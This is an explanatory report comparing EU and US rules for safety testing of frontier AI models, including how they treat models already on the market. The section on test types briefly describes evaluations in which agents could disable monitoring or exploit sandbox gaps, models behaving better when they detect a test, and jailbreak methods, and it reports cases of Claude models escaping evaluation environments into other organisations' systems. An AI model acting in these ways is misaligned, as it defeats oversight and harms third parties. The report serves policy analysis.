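# Mandatory safety testing of frontier AI models: which models the rules cover and how they are enforced

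## Testing rules for frontier AI models: what they require and which are in force

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have tried to make the companies that train these models check them for severe dangers: help with building biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and behaviour that escapes human control. These efforts are often called mandatory safety testing, but the term fits few of them. Most of the enacted laws require a company to publish an account of how it tests, which is a lighter duty than testing to a set standard. The American measures that come closest to compulsory testing are still bills.

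The developer of a model is the company that trains it and offers it to others; the EU term is "provider". Release means making the model available to people outside the developer. The term in EU law is "placing on the market", and American bills use "deploy" or "introduce into commerce". Internal use means that a developer runs a model for its own staff, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, so the developer cannot recall it.

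### Which models count

Most American texts define the models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models above 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model with one trillion parameters would therefore be covered if it were trained on 20 trillion tokens (about 1.2 × 10^26 operations) but not on 15 trillion (about 9 × 10^25). Later training counts too, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so another 2 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning would bring the 15-trillion-token model under the law.

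The EU sets a lower threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and regulators can designate smaller models as well.

A developer can count compute before training ends, but it is only a rough proxy for danger, and some drafters have tried to define the danger directly. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S.5061), a Senate bill from Mark Warner of Virginia, would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security, or public health or safety, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Under this definition, somebody must test a model to learn whether the testing rule applies to it. A new board based at the National Institute of Standards and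 Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, would design those evaluations.

Many laws and bills also set thresholds for company size. California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, uses both revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a large developer under that bill has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Under SB 53, a start-up with $80 million in revenue that has spent $1.5 billion training a frontier model would have to publish a report at each release and little else. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would also have to publish a safety framework, its written rules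 for assessing and limiting severe risks, and undergo a yearly audit.

American drafters also define the harm narrowly. The FRONTIER Act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone develop or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The scheme therefore does not include tests for bias or inaccuracy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine texts by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that the EU's rules are broader and also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

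### What a safety test consists of

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful when a skilled person tries hard to make it. The testers pick a task that stands in for the harm, such as correcting a faulty protocol for growing a virus or breaking into a simulated company network. To find the most the model can do, they usually switch off its refusals, give it tools such as a web browser and a place to run code, and let it try many times. Then they compare the result with a threshold, such as a human expert's score or a certain improvement in novices' work when the model helps them.

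Test results depend heavily on how much effort testers put in. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in every 200 attempts on average. A tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 78% chance of seeing no successes (0.995^50 ≈ 0.78). With 1,000 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. Both testers could truthfully report that they had tested the model for that capability, so a law that requires only "testing" does little to ensure that the testing is thorough.

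In safeguard tests, the refusals and filters stay on while people or other models try to defeat them. The testers disguise a forbidden request as fiction, or split it into harmless-looking pieces, and record how often they succeed and how many hours it took. The results matter most when the model has already shown a dangerous ability, because the safeguards are then the main thing keeping that ability from malicious users. They matter much less for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

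A test for loss of control runs the model as an agent, a program that acts over many steps with little supervision. Testers give it an opportunity to misbehave, such as a monitoring script it could disable or a gap in its sealed computer environment. They then check whether the model uses the opportunity and whether it hides having done so. The results are hard to interpret because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in actual use.

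The tests themselves can also go wrong. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents.

No single body is well placed to run all of these tests. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide to the Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee, who thought that tests for nuclear or biological weapons risks might need the government's national-security expertise, while a private tester might know more about AI agents that deceive their operators and escape.

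### When a duty to test can apply

A law can impose safety duties during training, during internal use, at release, or after release. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have safety protocols and a means of full shutdown in place before training began, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, focuses on release.

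Rules usually tie testing duties to a model's release because outsiders can see the release date and there is a finished model to examine. But a model can do damage before then. The escapes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed happened during the companies' own testing, when a duty triggered only by release would not yet apply. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring a large developer's framework to also assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and the FRONTIER Act would require the same.

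The case for testing models after release is that users find new ways around safeguards and new tools can make an old model more capable. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-point outline on 7 October 2026 that calls for "continuous" testing by the government and third parties.

### Four kinds of rule

The rules differ even more in what developers must do than in when they must do it. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish its testing practices, and testing duties require it to carry out tests. Access rules require it to open its model or records to an outsider. Approval rules forbid release until an authority has agreed. A single law can combine several of these.

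SB 53 is a disclosure rule. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers must also report safety incidents, such as loss of control over a model that ends in injury. The law requires testing only indirectly, because a large developer must run the tests its own framework commits it to, such as a biological-weapons test before each release, but no others. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies gain the means to check their claims.

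CSIS lists "performing a risk assessment" among the obligations common to all nine texts it compared, but it would be a stretch to call this a testing requirement. A developer can assess a model's risk by running experiments on it or by reasoning from an earlier model's results, and a law that requires only an assessment leaves that choice to the developer.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025 than it is now. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act follows California's disclosure model, with some differences in reporting and penalties.

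Of the laws in force covered here, only the EU AI Act explicitly requires testing. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. A Code of Practice, which providers may choose to sign, describes these duties in more detail. The Act does not require providers to use an outside evaluator.

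According to CSIS, a July 2025 version of California's SB 53 required developers to retain a third-party evaluator, but the final text did not, and a similar clause was dropped from New York's RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used such an evaluator. Illinois's SB 315 shares most of the duties in those laws but also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. An audit does not necessarily involve testing the model, since an auditor may establish from records alone that the developer followed its framework.

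Illinois's SB 315 is very probably law. The Future of Privacy Forum described it as awaiting the governor's signature in the weeks after it passed, but the Trahan office's July summary of the FRONTIER Act lists SB 315 among existing state statutes, and Ziosi in November names Illinois as a state with a framework inspired by California's.

None of the instruments in the table below requires an official to approve the test results before a model is released. The idea once had support within the industry. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023.

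| Instrument | Kind of rule | Main duty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Testing duty | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; reduce systemic risks | In force; duties began to apply in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report at release | In force since January 2026 |
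| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Disclosure | Broadly as in California | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and access | Broadly as in California, plus an independent audit | Passed in 2026; very probably law |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access, voluntary | Developers may show models to the government before release | In effect; places no duty on developers |
| White House accord | Access, voluntary | Internal controls and an external auditor or evaluator | Signed 29 September 2026; no legal force |
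| S.2938 | Access, as a condition of release | Take part in a federal testing programme | Senate bill, not passed |
| S.5061 | Access | Give the National Security Agency the model before release | Senate bill, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Disclosure and access | Published framework, audit, and an outside verifier for the largest developers | House bill, not passed; revised in November |
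| Cantwell outline | Testing duty and access | Continuous testing by government and third parties | Principles only, no bill text |

### The executive order of June 2026

The federal government came close to adopting a mandatory rule in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, with restricted access, and the White House began considering government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which models would be released "after they've been proven safe". However, Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, did not make such review mandatory.

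Under the order archived by AGORA as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether its model qualifies and can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government pick together. Because these partners receive the model before its public release, the government may see it well before the public does. The order rules out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

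The order's benchmarks deal with cyber capabilities and leave out biological weapons. The White House has finished the framework but does not plan to publish it or its evaluation criteria. *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, attacks that decision as unfair to smaller companies. It also means that outsiders cannot tell what a model had to do to pass, or whether "pass" means anything in this setting.

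Although access is voluntary, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. A developer could decline testing under the order without breaking any law.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which sets out four layers of controls.

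Each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not break into technical systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal.

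On paper, the accord covers more stages and more risks than the executive order. Its weakness is that the auditor assesses whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, but the accord itself sets no threshold that a model must stay under and specifies no test.

The accord also has no one to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding." Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he said he would appoint someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism. The companies already took some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The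 text says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

People who want binding rules doubt that developers will keep their promises while competing with each other. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters after the signing that a race between developers was driving unsafe decisions whose consequences the public bears, and that only liability, regulation and a change in the race would help. Opponents say burdensome rules would slow American companies and could end the country's lead over China. Some add that rules written early, while the technology is changing so fast, may lock in the wrong practices.

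### The bills in Congress

S.2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is the oldest of the main Senate bills and in one respect the toughest. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced models to take part and to hand over code, training data or weights on request. Developers that did not comply could not release their models, but those that did could lawfully release a model even if its test results were alarming.

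Warner's S.5061, from July 2026, would require developers to give the NSA the weights and software needed to run a covered model before release. The NSA could then offer guidance, but it could not withhold approval or compel the developer to fix anything, and the developer could release the model before the tests finished. King & Spalding call this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". Developers can refuse access under the executive order. The bill would remove that option but, like the order, would let them ignore the results.

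Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, using the state laws as a starting point. In June they had circulated a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have made every large developer retain a licensed independent verifier within a year of enactment and every six months after that. A verifier is an outside body that checks a developer's tests or safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would get a yearly compliance audit, and only the very large ones would need a licensed verifier, which would judge continuously whether their safeguards were adequate.

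That last task goes beyond SB 53. The verifier would judge whether the safeguards are good enough, whereas an auditor checks whether the company did what it said. The federal bill's standard is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the verifier a great deal of discretion. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency and would override state laws on the same subjects, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

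The FRONTIER Act was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). A revised version followed in November. Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act and Cantwell's outline of a SAFE AI Act are also proposals without legal force. King & Spalding judged in July that Warner's package was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats won both houses of the next Congress in November, which puts Cantwell in line to chair the Senate committee where her outline would become a bill.

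## Deciding whether the rule covers models already on the market

When a testing law begins to apply, people will already be using frontier models released earlier ("existing models"), and many will keep using them for months or years. Drafters have to decide what to require of those models' developers. Grandfathering means exempting an existing model from the new rule, permanently or temporarily. A grace period is a fixed time for its developer to comply.

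The EU AI Act has a separate article on whether its rules cover models already on the market. Under the main American texts, the answer mostly depends on the verb that defines the duty. A duty on anyone who "introduces" a model covers only future releases, while a duty on anyone who "operates" one also covers existing models.

### Covering new releases only

Warner's S.5061, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, is the clearest example of a rule that covers only new models. It would require a provider to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before the provider "introduces" the model "into interstate or foreign commerce". The bill does not define "introduces", but the word ordinarily means offering something for the first time. A provider could not meet the deadline for a model already on sale when the bill became law, so the duty would not apply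 to that model.

The bill's penalty clause applies only to someone who "violates subsection (c)", the access duty, and the developer of an existing model has not violated it. The clause looks broader at first because it sets a daily fine for as long as a model "is available" in commerce without the agency's security guidance, and an existing model is available every day.

The same section would create a registry at NIST of frontier models "that are available to the public", which includes existing models. But providers would have to register a model before introducing it, so the registry could open without any of the models then available, and their providers would have broken no rule. A drafter who wanted to include those models could add a second deadline, for instance by requiring the provider of any frontier model already on offer to register it within 60 days after the registry opens.

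The 21-day lead time also affects models due for release soon after the bill becomes law. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and a developer had planned a release for 10 March. To keep that date, the developer would have needed to give the NSA access by 17 February, before any law required it. Even if it gave access on the day of enactment, it would have to hold the release until 22 March. The section has no exemption for releases in the first three weeks after enactment, though one sentence could add it.

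A rule that covers only new releases is also poorly suited to a definition based on dangerous capability. The board that would design S.5061's evaluations has up to 120 days after enactment to hold its first meeting. If its tests later showed that a model already on sale before enactment was dangerous enough to count as a frontier model, the access clause would still place no obligation on the developer.

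### A grace period with a fixed end

The EU AI Act gives existing general-purpose models extra time and then applies the rules in full. Under Article 111(3), a provider that released its model before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Models released on or after 2 August 2025 have no statutory grace period.

Whether a model gets the grace period depends on when it was first released in the EU. The Act defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a model on the Union market. A model that Americans could use from July 2025 but Europeans only from September therefore gets no grace period. A provider that offered its model in the EU in July 2025 keeps the grace period when it signs up new customers in 2026, because those sales are not a first making available.

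The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) extend the grace period to later versions of a model already on the market. The Commission treats whatever a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the long initial training that gives a model its general abilities) as a single model, before and after release, and applies the grace period to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". On this reading, a developer that released a model in June 2025 could train it further in 2026, release the improved version, and still have until August 2027 to comply. A model from a new pre-training run would have to comply from its first day.

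Rules about training are also hard to comply with after the training is over. The Act requires providers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, but a company may have no good record of what it collected in 2022. Under the guidelines, providers of existing models need not retrain them or make them unlearn material if this is impossible for actions already performed, if some information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify each such gap in its copyright policy and training summary.

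That relief does not naturally extend to safety testing. The guidelines place the required explanations in two documents about data and copyright, and they do not mention model evaluations. The difference has a practical basis, because a developer may be unable to reconstruct a dataset from four years ago but can run a biological-weapons test on an old model as easily as on a new one if it still has the weights. A developer that tested nothing before August 2025 can still have results by August 2027.

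The Commission also promises some leniency to companies that fall outside Article 111(3). If a developer was training a model on 2 August 2025, or planning to, and expected trouble complying, it was to tell the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the rules, how and when it would comply. The Commission would give "particular consideration" to companies that had never released a model with systemic risk. This leniency has no fixed end date, but it affects only enforcement, and the companies' duties still apply in the meantime. The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act.

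Grace periods can be much shorter or longer than two years. Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. A paragraph that the EU added to Article 111 in 2026 gave providers until 2 December 2026 to meet this requirement for systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as the Schengen Information System, have until the end of 2030 to comply if they were on the market before August 2027.

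### Exempting a model until it changes

Article 111(2) exempts "high-risk" AI systems already on the market, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers, unless they undergo "significant changes in their designs" after the cut-off date. It sets no general deadline, so a system that never changes in that way can stay exempt for as long as anyone uses it.

The original cut-off was 2 August 2026. The amended paragraph refers instead to the date on which the high-risk rules begin to apply, which the July 2026 amendments postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Postponing the rules therefore also exempted more systems. For example, a hiring tool that first goes on sale in March 2027 would have missed the original cut-off by seven months, but is now exempt unless its design changes significantly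 after 2 December 2027. Any delay can have this effect when an exemption is tied to the rules' start date. Drafters can avoid it by writing the original calendar date into the exemption.

The EU exemption has two limits. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the system has changed. The exemption also does not apply to the Act's prohibitions in Article 5, so a system that uses a banned practice cannot stay on the market, even if it was released before the ban.

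The EU set a fixed deadline of August 2027 for general-purpose models instead of taking this approach. American drafters have used it for one of the duties they impose, the report a developer publishes at release. California's SB 53 requires its transparency report only for new frontier models and substantially modified versions of existing ones. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is similar, requiring the report when a developer deploys a model "that is new or includes a substantial modification". Neither requires a report for an unchanged model that predates it, so the developer of such a model may never have had to publish a risk assessment.

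### Attaching the duty to the developer

A law can also impose a duty on the company that covers every frontier model it has. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires a safety framework that "Applies to each frontier model of such developer", with no exception for models released earlier. Under the bill, the framework must explain how the company assesses whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally.

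Under the bill, a developer's framework would be due one year after enactment or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, a company that already qualified would have until 1 March 2028. A company that crossed the revenue and spending thresholds on 1 January 2028 would have until 31 March 2028. The deadline applies to the company as a whole rather than to each model, so the framework must by then cover models released three years earlier as well as those released the month before.

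Other parts of the bill cover existing models in the same way. The yearly audit checks compliance with the framework, so it covers any existing model to which the framework applies. Starting one year after enactment, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. A developer running a 2025 model on its servers is operating it, however one dates its deployment. The duty to report critical safety incidents and the power to issue emergency orders also apply to any of the developer's frontier models.

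The framework and audit duties, however, apply only to large developers. A start-up that had spent $600 million on AI development and had one frontier model on sale would fall below the bill's $1 billion spending threshold. It would have to report a critical safety incident involving that model, but it would not need a framework or an audit, and it would need a transparency report only if it substantially modified the model.

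California's SB 53 combines the same approaches. A large developer's framework applies to its frontier models regardless of when it released them, while the transparency report is required for new and substantially modified models. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California closely on these duties, so their frameworks most likely cover existing models too, while their transparency reports most likely do not. Illinois's independent audit should then cover existing models through the framework, as the federal audit would.

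A model covered by a framework may not undergo much testing. Under SB 53, a developer could promise to reassess released models every year or only when it changes them. The FRONTIER Act would give developers less latitude, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The bill itself would not require developers to test existing models by a certain date, but those regulations could.

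### How far S.2938 reaches

S.2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, has no clause on existing systems, so whether it covers them depends on its definitions. It would forbid anyone to "deploy" an advanced AI system without taking part in the Department of Energy's testing programme as required. If "deploy" refers only to a model's launch, the ban would not apply to models already on sale. If it also covers continuing to serve a model after launch, the ban could take existing models off the market.

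The bill defines deploying as an action by a developer to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a system outside its custody. "Release" suggests a single event, but companies sell and provide access every day. When a customer in 2027 pays for a model launched in 2025, the developer sells access to it in 2027, and provides access again each time the customer's program sends a request. On the plain wording, then, the ban covers an existing model that the developer runs on its own servers.

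A developer could reply that "an action taken" means the decision to put the system on the market, and that Congress would have mentioned existing products if it had meant to ban them. The developer could also invoke the presumption that American statutes do not apply retroactively. That argument seems weak for a hosted model, because the Supreme Court's test in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) is whether a law attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment, and the developer would still be selling access after that date.

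The rule applies differently to open-weight models. If a developer published the weights before enactment and thousands of people have copies, the release is complete and the ban cannot undo it. If the developer still offers the download on its own site, it is providing access and would have to comply or take the page down. It is less clear whether the ban applies to copies on other sites, because the definition of deploying includes only actions by a "covered" developer. That term includes anyone who "owns" or "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce, which probably leaves out a site that merely stores the file.

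The duty to take part in the programme applies to every covered developer, including one that "owns" an advanced system for commercial use, so it does not depend on the word "deploy". A company whose only such model came out in 2025 would still have to take part. Under the ban, a "person" may deploy a system only if they comply with the participation duty, so a developer that refused to hand over the weights of an old model could not lawfully deploy a new one either.

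A drafter who wants the rule to cover models already on the market should say so, for example by prohibiting a developer from releasing "or continuing to provide access to" a model. To exclude them, the drafter should write "first makes available", as the EU does. S.2938's wording could lead to a lawsuit over whether it covers the industry's most valuable products.

### Enactment, application and enforcement

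Whether a model counts as existing also depends on which date the drafters choose. A bill becomes law on its enactment date, its duties begin to bind on its application date, and an authority can begin to punish violations on its enforcement date. The last two dates can coincide, as they did when California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year after its signing.

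The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties by demanding information, obtaining access to models, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Existing models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft gives the same date for when the Commission can begin enforcing the duties for them.

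Article 111(3) treats models released before the application date as existing, including those released in the twelve months after the Act entered into force. A drafter could instead use the date the bill was enacted or introduced, which would leave developers less time to release models under the old rules. S.2938 and S.5061 set no separate start date for their main duties, and under American federal law a statute without one takes effect on enactment. A duty can therefore apply before anyone can perform it. For example, S.2938 requires developers to take part in a programme that the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up. A court would presumably excuse developers until the programme existed, but the bill contains no such exception.

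The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem for independent verifiers by making the deadline for retaining one depend on when one becomes available. A very large developer must retain a verifier within a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work, or within 90 days after the developer first qualifies as very large, whichever is later. The requirement would never take effect if the department licensed no such verifier. If it first licensed one on 1 December 2027, developers that were already very large would have until 1 December 2028.

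In the EU, the duties on providers of new models were binding from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the Commission's guidelines, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. It expected developers that were training a systemic-risk model, or had already trained one for later release, to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025. The consequences for a developer that ignored its duties during that year depend on whether it was still ignoring them when the year ended.

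A developer that released a systemic-risk model on 1 October 2025 without the required adversarial testing, and still had not done the testing by 1 December 2026, would have been in breach for fourteen months. The Commission would have been able to act for the last four. The guidelines say that from 2 August 2026 the Commission will use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date", which plainly includes this developer. Article 101 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of an infringement when it sets a fine. It is an open question whether "duration" here means fourteen months, because the duty applied throughout, or four, because the Commission had no power to fine before 2 August 2026.

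If the developer instead finished the testing in May 2026, its breach ended before the Commission could fine anyone, and the guidelines' reference to providers not compliant in August does not cover it. A fine would be a penalty that was not available at the time of the conduct. EU courts apply the principle against retroactive penalties to competition fines, which are similar in kind, so the developer would have a strong defence. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026, summarised on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, sets limitation periods for these proceedings. These periods restrict how far back the Commission can go for breaches it has the power to fine, but they do not extend that power to an earlier period.

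The year without enforcement thus worked much like a grace period for anyone who complied by the end of it. If drafters want early violations to count, they can state that fines may take account of the whole period since the duties began. If they want a true grace period, they should postpone the duties themselves, so that careful companies do not bear costs that others can avoid.

### When the threshold changes later

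Coverage can change after a law takes effect, because regulators can often adjust the compute threshold. Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. A change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and would apply "only with respect to obligations arising on or after its effective date".

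Under this clause the Under Secretary can only "increase" the thresholds, so a change can exempt models and companies from the rules but cannot bring new ones in. Developers remain liable for obligations they failed to meet before the change took effect. Suppose the Under Secretary published a final rule on 1 June 2029 raising the compute threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 operations. The earliest effective date would be 28 November. A developer that released a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in October without publishing a transparency report would still be liable for the missing report after the threshold rose, while a developer that released an identical model in December would not need to publish one.

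The clause is less clear about continuing duties. An obligation to publish a report arises on a particular day, but the obligation to follow a safety framework might arise once, when the framework first falls due, or again every day. If it arises only once, the October model would still be bound by its framework after dropping below the threshold, which can hardly be the intention. The bill could settle this by ending continuing duties for any model or developer that no longer meets the definition.

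The European Commission may raise or lower the AI Act's thresholds. When it designates a smaller model as posing systemic risk, the extra duties begin when the provider learns of the decision, however old the model is. The Act can therefore impose testing duties on an old model that regulators come to see as dangerous. Neither S.5061's access rule nor a threshold that can only be raised could do this.

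### The same model under each approach

The approaches give very different results for a single model. Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a large developer releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, which it runs on its own servers and never changes. The table shows how a law modelled on each text would apply to this model if the law took effect on 1 March 2027. Any delay written into a text runs from that date.

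| Approach | Text it follows | What the developer owes on the old model | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| New releases only | S.5061 | No access for the NSA and no registration | Never |
| Fixed grace period | EU AI Act, Article 111(3) | The same duties as for a new model, including testing; some relief on past training data | 1 March 2029 |
| Exempt until changed | EU AI Act, Article 111(2) | Nothing while the design stays the same | After a significant design change, if there is one |
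| Duty on the developer | California SB 53 | Coverage by the safety framework; no transparency report | 1 March 2027 |
| Duty on the developer, with a delay | FRONTIER Act, July text | Coverage by the safety framework and yearly audit; no transparency report | 1 March 2028 |
| Ban on providing access without compliance | S.2938, on its plain wording | Participation in federal testing; code, data or weights on request | When the programme opens, due by 30 May 2027 |

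## Arguments and evidence for and against exempting existing models

Exempting existing models from a duty to test is harder to defend than exempting them from duties about past training, at least while their developers still offer them. Lawmakers have often exempted existing products in other industries, and several of those exemptions lasted for decades even though lawmakers expected them to fade.

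### The case for exemption

Companies and their customers plan around the rules in force. A developer considers them when deciding what to train and what to charge, and a hospital may spend a year validating a records tool built on one model. Frisch (2007) describes the traditional objection to retroactive laws similarly: people act to get a result, and the law then changes the legal result.

Testing is also more disruptive when a model is already in wide use. If the law forbids offering an untested model and the tests overrun by a month, every business that depends on the model loses access to it for that month. The same delay to a new model only postpones benefits that nobody has yet.

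Existing models also have a track record, which new models lack. If millions of people have used a model for a year without disaster, that is some evidence that it is safe, but only weak evidence about rare catastrophes. A year without incident barely helps to distinguish a model with a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe from one with a 0.1% chance, because the first would get through the year without incident 99% of the time and the second 99.9% of the time.

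A more practical argument for exemption is that qualified evaluators are scarce. Suppose they can do 40 full evaluations a year, developers release 25 covered models a year, and 30 existing models are on the market when the law begins. The evaluators cannot test all 55 in the first year, and if they work in order of release date, the newest and most capable models will wait behind the old ones. Exempting the old models would solve this, but so would allowing two years to test them, since 25 new models and 15 old ones would take exactly 40 evaluations a year. Scarcity is therefore a better argument for a grace period than for a permanent exemption.

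### How long models stay in use

The remaining argument for exemption is that old models soon go out of use. This is roughly true of models that developers run on their own servers. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT at the end of April 2025, though software developers could still use it through the company's API. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT from May 2024 to February 2026. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026. These models stayed in service for about two years, so exempting a hosted model that is eight months old when the law takes effect might matter for about another sixteen months.

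Use of older models falls before developers withdraw them. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Developers publish little about how much their business customers use old models, which those customers may keep because they have built and tested products around them. User demand can also delay a retirement. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days, after they complained.

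A model with a small share of use can still account for a larger share of the risk. In a service with 300 million daily users, 0.1% is 300,000 people. Someone who wants help with a weapon can also choose which model to use, and may prefer an old one whose weaknesses other people have already found. Open-weight models also have no retirement date.

### The case against exemption

Some existing models are dangerous enough to be the reason for the law. Anthropic's Mythos, which prompted the White House to consider mandatory review, dates from April 2026, so a law that covered only models released after March 2027 would never require anyone to test Mythos.

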